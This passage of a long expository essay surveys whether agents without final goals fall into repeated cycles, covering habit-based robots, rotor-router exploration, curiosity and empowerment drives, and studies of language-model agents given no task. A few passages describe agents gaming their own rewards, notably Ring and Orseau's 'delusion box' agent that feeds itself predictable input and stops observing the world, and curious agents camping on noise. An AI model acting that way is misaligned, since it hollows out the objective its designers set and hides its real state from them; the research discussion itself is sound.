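where d, the node's closeness to the robot's present state, is 1 when the two coincide and falls to almost 0 a short distance away. A node's influence is proportional to 2/(1 + e^(−0.0025w)). An unvisited node therefore loses half its influence in about 440 time units and 85% of it in 1,000. To hold its weight, a node needs an average closeness of at least 0.1. So a habit survives if the movements it produces bring the robot back near each of its nodes often enough, and if something in the environment prevents those movements, the habit eventually fades. Egbert and Barandiaran conclude that the habit is not just the collection of nodes but the whole loop through controller, body and surroundings.

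In Egbert and Barandiaran's first experiment, the robot could move only along a line, with a light at one point. For 20 time units an outside signal drove it back and forth on one side of the light, and then the controller took over. The robot kept oscillating at about the same distance from the light, with about the same speed and width. When they moved it back to its starting place, it soon returned to the same oscillation, so the pattern was an attractor. But the robot couldn't have learned every pattern. If the training had switched from wide to narrow swings after ten seconds, it could not have reproduced the switch, because nothing in its sensors or motors indicates how much time has passed.

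The second experiment used a two-wheeled robot with two light sensors, moving on a flat plane. After 100 time units of training to approach a light or avoid it, the robot kept doing so on its own for longer than the nodes would have stayed effective without visits. The third experiment involved no training. Egbert and Barandiaran filled the controller with 5,000 nodes along random walks, then repeatedly put the robot in a random position and watched it for 100 time units. They sorted the final paths by eye into five kinds, including a square with rounded corners around the light. Some other randomly initialised robots had habits that kept them away from the light.

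The trained robots give better evidence than the untrained ones that habits sustain themselves. An unvisited node would lose only about 12% of its influence in a single trial of 100 time units, so an untrained robot could repeat a pattern for that long even if the visits did nothing to maintain it. The untrained robots do show that orderly, repeated movement can come from random beginnings, though some of it was temporary. One robot turned in tight loops that each brought it slightly closer to the light, until it reached unfamiliar states and a different set of nodes began to control its movement.

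Critics have objected that models of this kind are too minimal to explain intelligent behaviour. *Goal Oriented Behavior With a Habit-Based Adaptive Sensorimotor Map Network* (2022) responds with a network of sensorimotor maps that strengthens or weakens past movements depending on whether they support a larger structure of coordinated behaviour. A robot using this network learned to tell objects apart. But the researchers supplied that larger structure in advance, so the model's added ability comes from a standard that repetition alone doesn't provide.

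### Rhythms from a body and a floor

Some robots settle into rhythms without any stored movements to copy. Early work relied on *homeokinesis*, the principle that a controller should keep its body moving while keeping the movement predictable. *A novel plasticity rule can explain the development of sensorimotor intelligence* (Der and Martius, 2015) replaced this with a simpler rule, partly because earlier rules needed matrix inversions that real nerve cells are unlikely to perform. The robots in the paper are all simulated and have no task, reward or built-in curiosity.

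The controller is a single layer of artificial neurons. Joint sensors report angles x_j, and neuron i sends its motor the command y_i = tanh(Σ C_ij x_j + b_i), where the C_ij are connection weights and b_i is a threshold. The body then moves, and new sensor readings arrive that reflect both the command and everything else that acted on the joint, such as gravity or the floor. A rough *inverse model* works back from the change in these readings to the change in command that would normally have caused it. If we call that inferred change u_i, the weights follow

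τ dC_ij/dt = u_i (dx_j/dt) − C_ij.

Suppose the left knee bends and, a moment later, the right hip swings, perhaps because the floor pushed it. The rule strengthens the connection from knee to hip, so the next knee bend produces a command to swing the hip. Der and Martius sum this up as "chaining together what changes together". The rule's last term makes old weights fade with a time constant τ, which was 0.7 seconds in one experiment, so a rhythm has to constantly recreate the weights that produce it.

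Der and Martius show in an idealised case that repetition can strengthen itself without any reward. If two sensor readings trace out a circle, each new pair of readings is the previous pair rotated by a fixed angle. Averaged over one round, the rule yields weights proportional to this rotation, so a controller with these weights rotates the readings again. The weights must also have the right overall strength, which Der and Martius set with a gain factor. If the factor is too small, the robot comes to rest, and if it is too large, the movement becomes chaotic.

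With suitable settings, a humanoid robot with 18 motors fell face down, and the jolt set off small movements that the rule amplified. After a long series of different patterns, the robot settled into crawling forwards. It did so because the lower legs of a robot on its hands and knees make crawling backwards harder, not because the controller favoured either direction. Another robot sat with its hands fixed to the cranks of a wheel and, after some irregular pushing and pulling, began to turn it steadily. This worked only if the wheel was heavy enough for its momentum to push back on the arms. The hexapod, a six-legged robot, is a weaker example. It mostly swayed or jumped on the spot, and it walked only after Der and Martius added delayed sensor signals and set a few links in the inverse model by hand.

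These rhythms were metastable. The hexapod switched gaits when its front legs caught on an obstacle, when Der and Martius changed the delay of its sensor signals, and sometimes spontaneously. A push or a change of settings could end the crawling. The time constant τ governs how long a robot stays in one pattern before it moves on, often through a long transient. Since the rule involves no randomness, the variety comes from the physics of the body and its surroundings. Under a simpler learning rule based on the motor commands themselves, the hexapod's connections did not change even after a strong push. Der and Martius consider their own rule's sensitivity an advantage because it lets the robot discover new movements, but it also means the robot may not settle into a single lasting cycle. Egbert and Barandiaran's first robot, whose nodes keep half their influence for about 35 swings, returned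 to its old habit after a disturbance, whereas a robot that retains little from before the last second may find a different one.

### Stable cycles that are not the best

A cycle that strengthens itself isn't necessarily a good one. If the robot in the flat learns only by repetition, while its owner rewards visits to the study as before, four of its eight possible sets of habits produce the best cycle, a shuttle between the study and another room. Two take it round all three rooms, which earns a third less. The last two keep it between the kitchen and the hall, where it earns nothing unless it slips. The habit rule doesn't use the points, so this shuttle is exactly as stable as the best one. Egbert and Barandiaran observe that a habit can help or harm its host. It can also stop other habits from forming, since a robot that always turns away from the light never reaches the states in which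 it could learn what to do there.

Georgeon and Ritter (2011), in *An intrinsically-motivated schema mechanism to model and simulate emergent cognition*, built an agent whose shortfall can be measured. It lives on a small grid with a loop of empty squares, and each of its possible interactions has a fixed value: 5 for moving forward, −5 for bumping into a wall, −1 for turning or for touching a wall, and 0 for touching an empty square. When one interaction follows another, the agent stores them as a pair and counts how often the pair occurs. When the first interaction occurs again, the pair proposes the second with a force equal to the count times the second's value. The agent adds up the proposals for each interaction and picks the one with the highest total. After it has met a pair four times, it can carry out the pair as one unit and join that unit to others, so it builds long sequences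 from short ones.

Repetition therefore strengthens this agent's tendency to choose interactions with positive values and avoid those with negative ones. If every value were zero, all the proposals would tie, and the agent would keep choosing at random without ever settling into a routine. Unlike Egbert and Barandiaran's robot, it needs its inborn values to form a routine, which makes it a borderline case of an agent without final goals. It has no task and no way to register that it has reached a goal, but it pursues some interactions for their own sake, which makes them final goals by the plain definition.

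Georgeon and Ritter ran the agent 100 times, clearing its memory before each run, and every run ended in a stable sequence, after 72 decisions on average. The best possible sequence is to move forward twice and then turn, which yields 3 points per step. The agent found it in 22 runs. The average over all runs was 1.92 points per step and the worst was 0.40, while an agent with no learning averaged −0.93. In most runs, the agent first learned to touch the square ahead before moving, which protects it from collisions, and then built longer sequences that included this check. In one such run, it settled on a six-step sequence worth 1.33 points per step. Georgeon and Ritter remark that the agent has "no way of knowing" whether its final sequence is the best one. It repeats the sequence because, from what it has learned so far, the alternatives look less satisfying.

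The inborn values also determine which behaviour counts as best. When Georgeon and Ritter made turning pleasant, the agent learned to spin on the spot forever. It was doing well by its own values, although the researchers did not find the behaviour very interesting.

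## Do curiosity and other built-in drives end in cycles?

Most built-in drives eventually lead to some kind of repetition, but what the agent repeats depends on the drive. A robot that learns only by repetition can shuttle between the kitchen and the hall forever, because it has no reason to visit the study. A curious robot has a reason to go there, but a drive to explore can also produce a cycle, which can cover the robot's surroundings evenly.

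### A tour of three rooms

Suppose the robot in the three-room flat always leaves a room by an exit it has never used or, if it has used them all, by the one it used longest ago. Kitchen to hall and hall to kitchen count as separate passages, so the flat has six. The kitchen is room 0, the hall is room 1 and the study is room 2.

The robot starts in room 0. It hasn't used any exit yet, so it picks arbitrarily and goes to room 1, then room 2, then back to room 0. It has already gone from room 0 to room 1, so it now goes to room 2. From there it has already gone to room 0, so it goes to room 1. From room 1 it has already gone to room 2, so it returns to room 0. It has now used all six passages, in the order 0-1-2-0-2-1-0. In every room, the exit it used longest ago is the one it took first, so it repeats the same six moves. Each cycle takes it round the flat once in each direction, and it reverses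 direction in room 0.

If the robot makes a different first choice, its tour has the same shape but turns back in the hall or the study. The earlier robot, which heads for the *room* it has gone longest without visiting, uses only three of the six passages.

We can also write this drive as a reward equal to the number of moves since the robot last used the passage it takes. On the tour, every move earns 6. No behaviour could average more, because over T moves the waiting times for any one passage add up to at most T, so the total reward from all six passages is at most 6T. The robot therefore earns the highest possible average reward, even though it looks only one move ahead.

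Mathematicians call this rule the *rotor-router*. Each place has a pointer to the next exit to take, and the pointer moves on to the following exit each time the agent leaves (Bampas, Gąsieniec and colleagues, *Robustness of the Rotor-Router Mechanism*). The agent needs no memory because the pointers hold all the information. Priezzhev and colleagues proved that on any finite connected network, the agent ends up repeating a closed tour that uses every passage once in each direction.

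Let m be the number of two-way passages and D the network's diameter, the number of moves between the two places that are furthest apart. *Lock-in Problem for Parallel Rotor-router Walks* (Chalopin, Das and colleagues, 2014) restates a 2003 theorem by Yanovski, Wagner and Bruckstein: the agent settles into a tour of 2m moves after at most 2mD steps, wherever it starts and wherever the pointers point. In the flat, m = 3 and D = 1, so the theorem guarantees a six-move tour after at most six moves, though the robot never needs more than one move to join a tour.

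The tour is even because, by the finite-state argument, the agent's position and the pointers together eventually repeat. Over one such cycle every pointer returns to where it began, so the agent leaves a place x by each of its exits equally often, say c(x) times. If x has d neighbours, the agent leaves it d·c(x) times. It must enter x equally often, and it enters from each neighbour y c(y) times. So d·c(x) is the sum of c over the neighbours, which makes c(x) their average. If x has the largest c, its neighbours must therefore have the same c, as must their neighbours, and so on, so c is the same across the whole network.

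We can show that the agent uses each passage only once per tour using a lemma that Bampas and colleagues take from Priezzhev's group. Counting from any use of a passage, that passage is the first one the agent uses twice. So between two consecutive uses of one passage, the agent uses every other passage at most once. Since it uses all passages equally often in the long run, it must use each of the others exactly once.

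The theorem is far stronger than the general argument about finite states. A 10 by 10 grid of rooms, with a door between each pair of neighbours, has 180 two-way passages and a diameter of 18. The agent and pointers together have about 10⁵⁷ possible states, and a random rule on that many states would typically run for more than 10²⁸ steps before repeating a state. The rotor-router settles into a tour of 360 moves within 6,480 steps.

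If the pointers or passages change, the agent settles into a tour again, though possibly in a different order. Bampas and colleagues prove that after someone resets k pointers or adds k passages, this takes a number of steps at most proportional to m times the smaller of k and D. If someone removes a passage without splitting the network, it takes at most a number of steps proportional to m times the length of the shortest loop that contained the passage.

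However, the evenness depends on the details of the rule. In *Derandomizing Random Walks in Undirected Graphs Using Locally Fair Exploration Strategies*, Cooper, Ilcinkas and colleagues (2011) study an agent that always takes the door it has used least recently, in either direction. Its behaviour still becomes periodic, but it can be extremely uneven. They build a chain of identical blocks in which the agent uses the first door of each block six times for every four uses of the last. The ratio multiplies from block to block, so in a chain of 20 blocks, which has only 121 rooms, the agent uses one door about 3,300 times as often as another. Choosing the most neglected neighbouring room can also work badly, because the time between visits to a room may grow exponentially with the number of rooms.

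With several agents on the same network, the pattern can take much longer to repeat. Yanovski and colleagues conjectured that 2m steps would still be enough, but Chalopin and colleagues disproved this with a network of loops whose lengths are different prime numbers. For example, the combined pattern on loops of 5, 7 and 11 rooms repeats only every 385 steps, even though each loop repeats quickly on its own. Each agent still ends up circling its own closed route.

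A drive to explore produces a cycle only if there is a limited amount to explore. *Eulerian walkers on ℤ² have range exponent 2/3* (2026) studies the walk on an infinite square lattice whose arrows initially point in random directions. The walker returns to every site infinitely often but also keeps reaching new ones, so it never settles into a closed tour. The number of sites it has visited after t steps grows roughly as t^(2/3).

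### What happens when there is little left to learn

The robot that takes its oldest exit never runs out of motivation, because each exit becomes more attractive the longer it goes unused. Curiosity often does run out. Baldassarre (2019), in *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning*, contrasts hunger, which returns some time after a meal, with motives to gain a particular piece of knowledge, which tend to disappear for good once the agent has it. So hunger readily produces a cycle, while this kind of curiosity looks more like a temporary phase.

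*Prediction error* is a common measure of curiosity. The agent has a model f that predicts the next state from the current state and action, and its reward is the size of the error, ‖s_{t+1} − f(s_t, a_t)‖. At first the model is wrong about nearly everything unfamiliar, so the agent seeks out new places. The reward shrinks as the model improves. In a finite, deterministic world, a good enough learner eventually makes no errors, so every action earns zero reward. The agent will then wander if it chooses among actions at random, but it may settle into a routine if it chooses by habit.

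In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda and colleagues had curious agents control both paddles in the video game Pong. The score was meaningless because the agents were playing both sides, so the researchers measured the length of the games instead. Rallies grew longer until they broke the game's emulator, which radically changed the colours on the screen, and the agents' policy collapsed. A plausible reason for the long rallies is that a missed ball leads back to a familiar opening position, while a rally keeps producing situations that are harder to predict. Returning a ball again and again is repetitive, but the experiment doesn't show whether the agents would have repeated an exact sequence of moves, or what they would have done once they could predict the whole game.

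An agent can also seek *learning progress*, the amount by which its error falls when it updates its model:

‖f_old(s_t, a_t) − s_{t+1}‖ − ‖f_new(s_t, a_t) − s_{t+1}‖.

Such an agent spends its time where it is improving fastest and moves on when the improvement slows. When it has learned all it can, it too has no preference between actions, unless it forgets. Baldassarre notes that curiosity about a fact can return if the agent forgets it. If the robot steadily forgot each room while it was away, it would have the most to relearn in the room it had neglected longest, and it might end up cycling through the rooms much as before.

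*Novelty counts* give a bonus that fades more gradually. The agent counts its visits N(s) to each state and receives a bonus such as 1/√N(s), so it starts by seeking out places it has rarely been. After a million visits to a state, the bonus there is a thousandth of its original size, but it never reaches zero, and the least-visited state still has the largest bonus. Cooper and colleagues show that an agent which always takes its least-used door covers the whole network in a time at most proportional to mD, and in the long run uses every door equally often. Its order of visits need not settle into a cycle, though, because counts often tie and the rule does not specify how to break ties.

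Designers can change how fast these motives fade. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes bonuses for reaching states that the agent has not yet visited in the current episode. The record of visited states resets with each episode, so the agent has a reason to repeat the same route every time. *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a bonus that instead disappears as the agent masters a state.

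Programmers often rescale an episode's novelty against the other episodes in the same batch, which can hide the loss of motivation. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review by Anatoly Belikov, explains that as an agent's episodes grow more alike, the rescaling magnifies the small differences that remain. The agent keeps collecting rewards for the most novel episode in each batch while its exploration as a whole narrows.

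### Noise and toys

Unpredictable noise affects curious agents differently because it never becomes familiar. Suppose the study contains a screen that shows a new 0 or 1 every minute, each with probability one half. The best forecast is 0.5, and it is wrong by 0.5 every time. Once the robot can predict everything else, only the screen still gives it a reward for prediction error, so it stays in the study and watches. Researchers call this the *noisy TV* problem. The robot repeats the same action every minute, staying put, even though its observations never settle into a pattern.

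Count-based bonuses do not reliably stop an agent from being drawn to noise. Suppose an agent earns a bonus of 1/√N the Nth time it sees a label. If its T observations are spread evenly over L labels, the bonuses add up to about 2√(LT), so watching a screen that shows four labels at random earns about twice as much as watching a view that never changes. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) analyses an agent that can either keep a random display running or make an inspection that tells it something about its world. Over a long enough period, a count-based bonus favours the display. So do rewards for prediction error, even when the agent already knows the display is random and values the future almost as much as the present, because neither reward distinguishes noise from information.

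Learning progress distinguishes randomness from what an agent can still learn, because the agent cannot get better at predicting a fair coin after it has learned the odds. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* proposes monitoring learning progress for this reason. Belikov instead describes training a model to infer which action the agent took between two states, and measuring novelty only in the features the model uses to do this. Those features mostly reflect what the agent can control, so a random screen no longer attracts the agent.

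A curious agent can also repeat one action forever if it seeks to learn the current state of the world rather than the rules by which the world works. Each roll of a fair die gives such an agent ln 6 ≈ 1.79 nats of information, although it learns nothing new about dice. Belikov calls this failure "camping on a toy".

### Keeping options open

*Empowerment* is a drive that does not depend on learning. It measures how much an agent could influence what it will observe. Formally, it is the largest possible mutual information between the agent's action A and its next observation S′,

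E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s),

where the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If every action has a definite result, empowerment is simply log₂ of the number of different results the agent can bring about. An agent in the middle of a grid that can move in four directions has log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, point out that empowerment depends on what an agent could do next, whereas curiosity depends on what it has done before. Empowerment therefore provides a motive even when there is nothing new to learn. But it rewards the agent for having options, whether or not the agent uses them. Suppose someone shuts the door between the kitchen and the study. In the hall, the robot has three options (kitchen,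 study or staying put), or 1.58 bits of empowerment, while in either of the other rooms it has two, or 1 bit. A robot that maximises empowerment one step ahead goes to the hall and stays there.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues found much the same in a simulated building with four rooms, where agents had to eat to keep moving. An agent that looked five steps ahead preferred the middle of a room, from which it could reach the most places. It went to the food when its energy ran low, then alternated between the two places "ad nauseam". In a second simulation, the agent controlled a cart with a pole hinged on top. It kept the pole near upright, because small pushes from that unstable position lead to the most varied results. The agent had to make constant corrections, but its path was highly predictable.

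Some agents also train a policy to make the actions they actually take informative, and these agents do use their options. Belikov expects them to get stuck on toys too, such as a switch with many settings that responds reliably to every touch. A robot with a notebook can earn the highest reward by writing random symbols in it, because reading the notebook later reveals exactly which symbols the robot chose. Two agents that exchange messages can do equally well if one sends random messages and the other always gives the same reply to the same message. In these cases the agent repeats a kind of activity but not a fixed sequence, because the reward depends on varied choices.

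Combining several drives may only delay cycling. Belikov considers an agent that draws pictures and receives rewards for control, for structure within each picture and for variety among the pictures. Each reward rules out some trivial way to earn the others. But once the agent has found a limited family of pictures that score well, it may "cycle among them indefinitely". Belikov argues that exploration continues only if the set of challenges keeps growing, for example because competitors adapt or the agent's objectives change as old behaviour becomes common.

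Belikov also doubts that a better reward alone can prevent camping, and proposes changing the environment to discourage it. If every action uses energy and a tired agent's movements become unreliable, an agent that values control has a reason to leave its toy and look for food. It should then settle into a longer cycle of foraging, playing and returning to its base. Rivals may disrupt this cycle, unless they are predictable or each agent keeps to its own toy. Belikov proposes experiments on these ideas but reports no results from them, so how well scarcity would sustain exploration is still unknown.

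### Avoiding surprise

According to some theories of the brain, agents try to make their observations *less* surprising, which is the opposite of curiosity as usually understood. The surprise of an observation o is −ln p(o), where p(o) is the probability the agent gave it. An agent that minimises surprise will at first leave confusing places or learn to predict them. After that, any perfectly regular input will satisfy it, so going round the same three rooms for ever works as well as standing still in silence.

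The *dark room objection* is that such an agent should find a dark, quiet room and stay there until it dies, which animals do not do. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau reach a similar conclusion about an idealised agent that gets a point for each correct prediction. They give it a "delusion box", which can replace its sensory input with any sequence the agent chooses. Once the agent is confident that the box exists, it programs the box to produce a predictable sequence and stops observing the world. An agent that seeks knowledge has no such incentive, because the box can only return what the agent put into it. Ring and Orseau argue for these results without fully proving them, and their agents have more computing power than any real machine, but the reasoning is simple enough to apply to weaker agents that can choose their surroundings.

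Defenders of surprise reduction reply that surprise depends on the kind of creature the agent is. An animal's model of the world includes expectations about its own body, such as being fed and warm. In a dark room it would soon grow hungry, which would be very surprising given those expectations. So it should leave to look for food, and may tolerate some uncertainty on the way.

This reply explains why an animal wouldn't starve in the dark, but only by building preferences into its expectations. Under the *free energy principle*, the best-known theory of this type, an agent compares the states it expects to reach with a target distribution over states. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that, in one recent version of the theory, an optimal agent needs no randomness. Its choices vary only where several actions are equally good, and in their simulations it kept to a small part of the building.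 They also prove that in a deterministic world, with an unlimited horizon and discounting, the agent is equivalent to one that gets a reward of 1 for each step it stays alive. A fixed policy in a finite deterministic world must end in a cycle, so the agent ends up repeating a routine that keeps it fed instead of staying in the dark room.

### Agents that stay varied by design

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues propose a drive that rewards variety itself. Their *maximum occupancy principle* adds up the agent's rewards for unlikely actions and unlikely results, with weights α and β as before, and values a state by the discounted total the agent can expect from then on:

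V(s) = E Σ γᵗ [α H(A|s_t) + β H(S′|s_t,a_t)].

Here H is *entropy*, the average of −ln p over the possible outcomes. It is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all are equally likely. The first term therefore pays for variety of action and the second for variety of results. The best policy takes action a in state s with a probability proportional to

exp[(β H(S′|s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′))/α],

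where the sum is over possible next states s′.

An exponential is never zero, so every available action keeps some probability. As long as the agent has a real choice, it will eventually depart from any fixed sequence. In the flat with all doors open, the three rooms are equally good, so the robot chooses each of its three options a third of the time and wanders at random. With the door between the kitchen and the study shut, and with α = 1 and γ = 0.9, the occupancy-seeking robot prefers the hall, as the empowerment-maximising robot does. Both value having options, but the occupancy-seeking robot is also rewarded for using them. When it is in the hall, it leaves 59% of the time, and it spends just under half its time there overall.

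In the four-room building, an occupancy-seeking agent with enough food visited every location. An agent rewarded for food lingered at one food source, although the researchers had added enough random actions to make it live about as long as the first agent. An agent that moved entirely at random died before it got far. When the occupancy-seeking agent's energy was low, it headed for food with little or no variation, because death would end all future variety.

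Another simulation put a mouse, a cat and one food source in an arena with an obstacle. The mouse had to eat, and the cat tended to chase it. An occupancy-seeking mouse often teased the cat and led it round the obstacle, which cleared the way to the food. It went clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often, whereas a mouse rewarded only for staying alive went clockwise in up to 90% of its rounds. Because it needed food, even the more varied mouse repeated a rough routine of luring, circling and eating, though the details changed each time.

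The drive also worked with more complex bodies. With the cart and pole, the occupancy-seeking agent swung the pole from side to side, while an agent rewarded for survival kept it nearly upright. A simulated four-legged robot learned to stand and walk about, and sometimes jumped and spun. When the researchers added food and placed the robot far from it, the robot went straight to the food before starting to roam. These results show that an agent can behave sensibly without settling into a fixed routine, but they don't show that curiosity in general prevents such routines, since this objective rewards variation at every step.

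The second term of the reward can still attract these agents to noise. When Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made movement in one of the four rooms random, agents with a higher β, which gives more weight to varied results, spent more time in that room. Agents with a higher γ, which gives more weight to the future, spent less time there, because an agent that can't control its movements can't reliably reach food. This fits Belikov's view that scarcity can draw an agent away from an attractive distraction. When the state included a randomly moving pet behind a fence, the same term produced what the researchers call a basic form of altruism. The agent left the fence open about half the time with β = 0 and nearly always with β = 1, since a free pet made the future more varied.

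The table compares the drives in a finite world.

| Drive | What the agent maximises | Early behaviour | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest exit first | Time since it last used a passage | Tries unused exits | Fixed tour that uses every passage once each way |
| Novelty counts | A bonus that shrinks with each visit | Seeks rarely visited places | Keeps making rounds, not always in the same order; a random display may hold it |
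| Prediction error | The error in its forecasts | Seeks unfamiliar places | No preference once it can predict everything; watches noise if there is any |
| Learning progress | The fall in its errors | Goes where it improves fastest | No preference once it stops improving, unless it forgets |
| Empowerment | The influence it could have on what it observes | Moves to where it has most options | Stays there, or alternates with a food source |
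| Surprise reduction | The probability of what it observes | Seeks predictable or expected conditions | Any predictable routine; with built-in expectations, one that meets them |
| Maximum occupancy | The variety of its future actions and their results | Spreads out | Varied behaviour, with regular trips for food if it needs to eat |

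## What do language-model agents do when given no task?

Language-model agents with no task tend to keep to a theme or a kind of activity typical of the model, and they sometimes repeat themselves almost word for word. Their tendencies come from training, not from a drive written as a formula. A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving each possible next token a probability based on the text so far. A *language-model agent* is a language model run repeatedly by a program called a *scaffold*, which carries out the actions the model writes and adds the results to its input. A setting called *temperature* controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At zero, it always chooses the most probable one.

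### Eighteen runs without a task

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models three times each, for ten rounds per run. The prompt included the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want." After each round, the scaffold gave the agent's final text back to it as a private note. The agent could also keep notes in a memory that lasted for the whole run and send messages to a human operator, who wrote only in reply. It had no other tools and couldn't run code.

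Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns. In *systematic production* (seven runs), the agent set itself a project and worked through it. One o3 agent read up on ant colonies, invented a search algorithm in which simulated ants also leave repellent trails, wrote a program for it and found four bugs by working through the code in its notes. In *methodological self-inquiry* (four runs), the agent ran experiments on itself. A Gemini agent predicted that it would begin its next round by messaging the operator, but it began by rereading its description of itself, and it spent the last round analysing the failed prediction. In *recursive conceptualization* (seven runs), the agent philosophised about its own nature. One Opus agent went from the Ship of Theseus to Gödel's theorems to theories of consciousness.

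| Model | Temperature | Production | Self-inquiry | Conceptualization | Messages to operator per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
| o3 | 0.1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Grok 4 | 0.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.15 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7.7 |

GPT-5, o3 and Opus 4.1 each showed a single pattern across all three of their runs. This is unlikely to be luck. If we shuffled the 18 labels among the runs at random, three or more models would get the same label for all their runs only about 1.2% of the time.

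However, that calculation treats a model's three runs as independent, and at temperatures between 0 and 0.2 the runs start out nearly identical. We may therefore learn little more from three similar runs than from one. Low temperature can't be the whole explanation, because Grok 4 ran at temperature zero and still showed all three patterns, while Opus 4.1 had one of the highest settings and showed only one pattern. But a fair test of how stable these tendencies are would use ordinary temperatures and many more runs.

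### What the set-up contributed

The agents were less free than the phrase "do what you want" suggests. The same prompt described each of them as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore, so an agent that did nothing, or repeated one action, would have disobeyed its instructions. Szeider reports that all the agents spontaneously fell into a loop of reflecting and planning, but the scaffold fed each round's output through a template for reflection and planning. The agents also had only a memory and a correspondent to work with, so they had little to investigate apart from ideas and themselves.

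The operator's replies may also have influenced the agents. Three models wrote to the operator more often than the others did, and all nine of their runs turned inward, while seven of the other nine runs were productive. Inward-looking agents may simply have more questions, but the replies did change some runs. When the operator mentioned being mortal, the Opus agent made finitude the theme of its last rounds.

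Agents can behave differently in other surroundings. *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026), a much larger study, put ten models in folders of public-service records, such as a city's budget proposals or a hospital's staffing tables. Nothing in a folder changed unless the agent changed it. In 1,800 runs of up to 50 turns at a temperature of 0.7, the prompt was "Do what you want.", "You have no assigned task." or an invitation to explore and decide. Agents read the records in 96.9% of these runs but produced a file or set themselves a task in only 18.7%. In 80.3% of the 1,800 runs, the agent wrote no file and continued until it ran out of turns or time. When explicitly asked for a summary, agents produced something in 86.0% of runs.

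Across all 2,400 runs, including those with the explicit request, agents spent 27.3% of turns rereading files they had already read. In one typical run, Llama-3.1-8B listed directories on 36 of its 50 turns, and in between created four empty directories and wrote the same sort of placeholder file three times. This behavior is closer to an action cycle than anything in Szeider's study. An agent driven by novelty or learning progress would have had no reason to reread a file that couldn't have changed. Kozachek and Srivastava counted kinds of action but didn't look for repeated sequences, so strict cycles could be common or rare in these runs.

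Claude Sonnet 4 behaved differently in the two studies when given no task. In Szeider's study, it studied itself or philosophised in every run. Among the public records, it typically read each file once, wrote a single summary and stopped. The second scaffold gave it something to read and a "finish" action, which the first lacked.

Some differences between models carry over from one setting to another. Kozachek and Srivastava compared their runs with 1,000 runs of the same models in a nearly empty folder. The models ranked similarly in both settings by how often they produced something (a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 means identical rankings), but not by whether they read before acting (0.19).

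### Default tendencies or chosen goals?

Szeider thinks the patterns most plausibly come from training on human text, not from self-awareness. Other studies support this, because agents often pick projects that would appear many times in their training data. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) had a small model, Qwen3-4B, set its own tasks. It wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a palindrome checker and several programs that test for perfect or square numbers, all standard beginners' exercises.

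Ou (2026), in *Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments*, informally reports something similar. Ou gave coding agents a clean computer and no goal, let each run for 42 iterations, and restarted from scratch several times. Claude always built Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, always built a to-do list, though the programming language sometimes changed. Ou interprets these choices as samples from what the models learned in training. The result is striking but anecdotal, because the essay doesn't give the number of restarts. Carrigan's *What do LLMs do when they are left alone?* offers even less evidence, since each model was asked only once to do whatever it wanted. Opus 4.6 made a piece of interactive art, and GPT 5.4 Pro wrote a poem. None of this work covers the strongest models of late 2026.

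An agent can keep returning to the same theme without repeating a cycle of actions. Ou's Claude agent kept working on one simulation, but its actions changed as it added displays, rules and statistics until the code broke. When given a guideline to spend about 80% of its effort improving existing work and 20% exploring, it moved into more advanced mathematics instead of piling up shallow features.

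Some evidence supports the claim that agents choose goals of their own. The o3 agent with the ant algorithm made a plan, stored it, followed it for several rounds and corrected its mistakes, which is more than a reflex. A project that originates in training could still be a goal, since people's goals have causes too. But the run shows only that the agent can pursue a project once it has one. If the project were a final goal, we would expect the agent to keep pursuing it when the tools, the wording of the prompt or the surroundings changed. Sonnet 4 behaved differently in two set-ups, which suggests that the o3 agent might not.

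Agents' accounts of their own motives don't help much in explaining what they do. *What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2026) describes an experiment in which four models faced an impossible task and rated how unpleasant it was on a seven-point scale. Some of them had a tool that only returned a message saying their processing state had been reset. After using it, they lowered their ratings by 1.17 points on average, although the task was still impossible. If irrelevant wording can shift such reports this much, an agent's statement that it feels "drawn" to a subject is weak evidence of a goal. A simpler explanation fits the results so far: agents fall back on defaults learned in training, and which defaults appear depends on the set-up.

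Sometimes the scaffold largely determines what the agent does. The agent in *GenericAgent* (2026) starts working on its own when its user has been away for more than 30 minutes. It is given no specific task, but it picks from built-in routines for patrolling and self-improvement.

### From recurring themes to repeated text

Ten rounds are too few to show whether an agent will eventually repeat itself. Szeider's scaffold included a warning for agents whose reflections became too similar, but it rarely went off, so the agents were still varying their work when the runs ended. *Does AI Get Bored?* (Kellogg, 2025) describes longer, informal trials with much less stimulation. Models had to get through ten simulated hours, and the only reply they received to each message was the time remaining. They often produced long runs of messages, each nearly identical to the one before.

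Repetition can also come from poor memory. The Qwen agent that Nachkov and colleagues studied sometimes finished a task without recording that it had done so, and then set itself the same task in the next run. The finite-state argument applies here because if a run leaves no trace, the next one starts from the same state. The agent chose the most varied tasks when its instructions encouraged it to store each task with the action and outcome.

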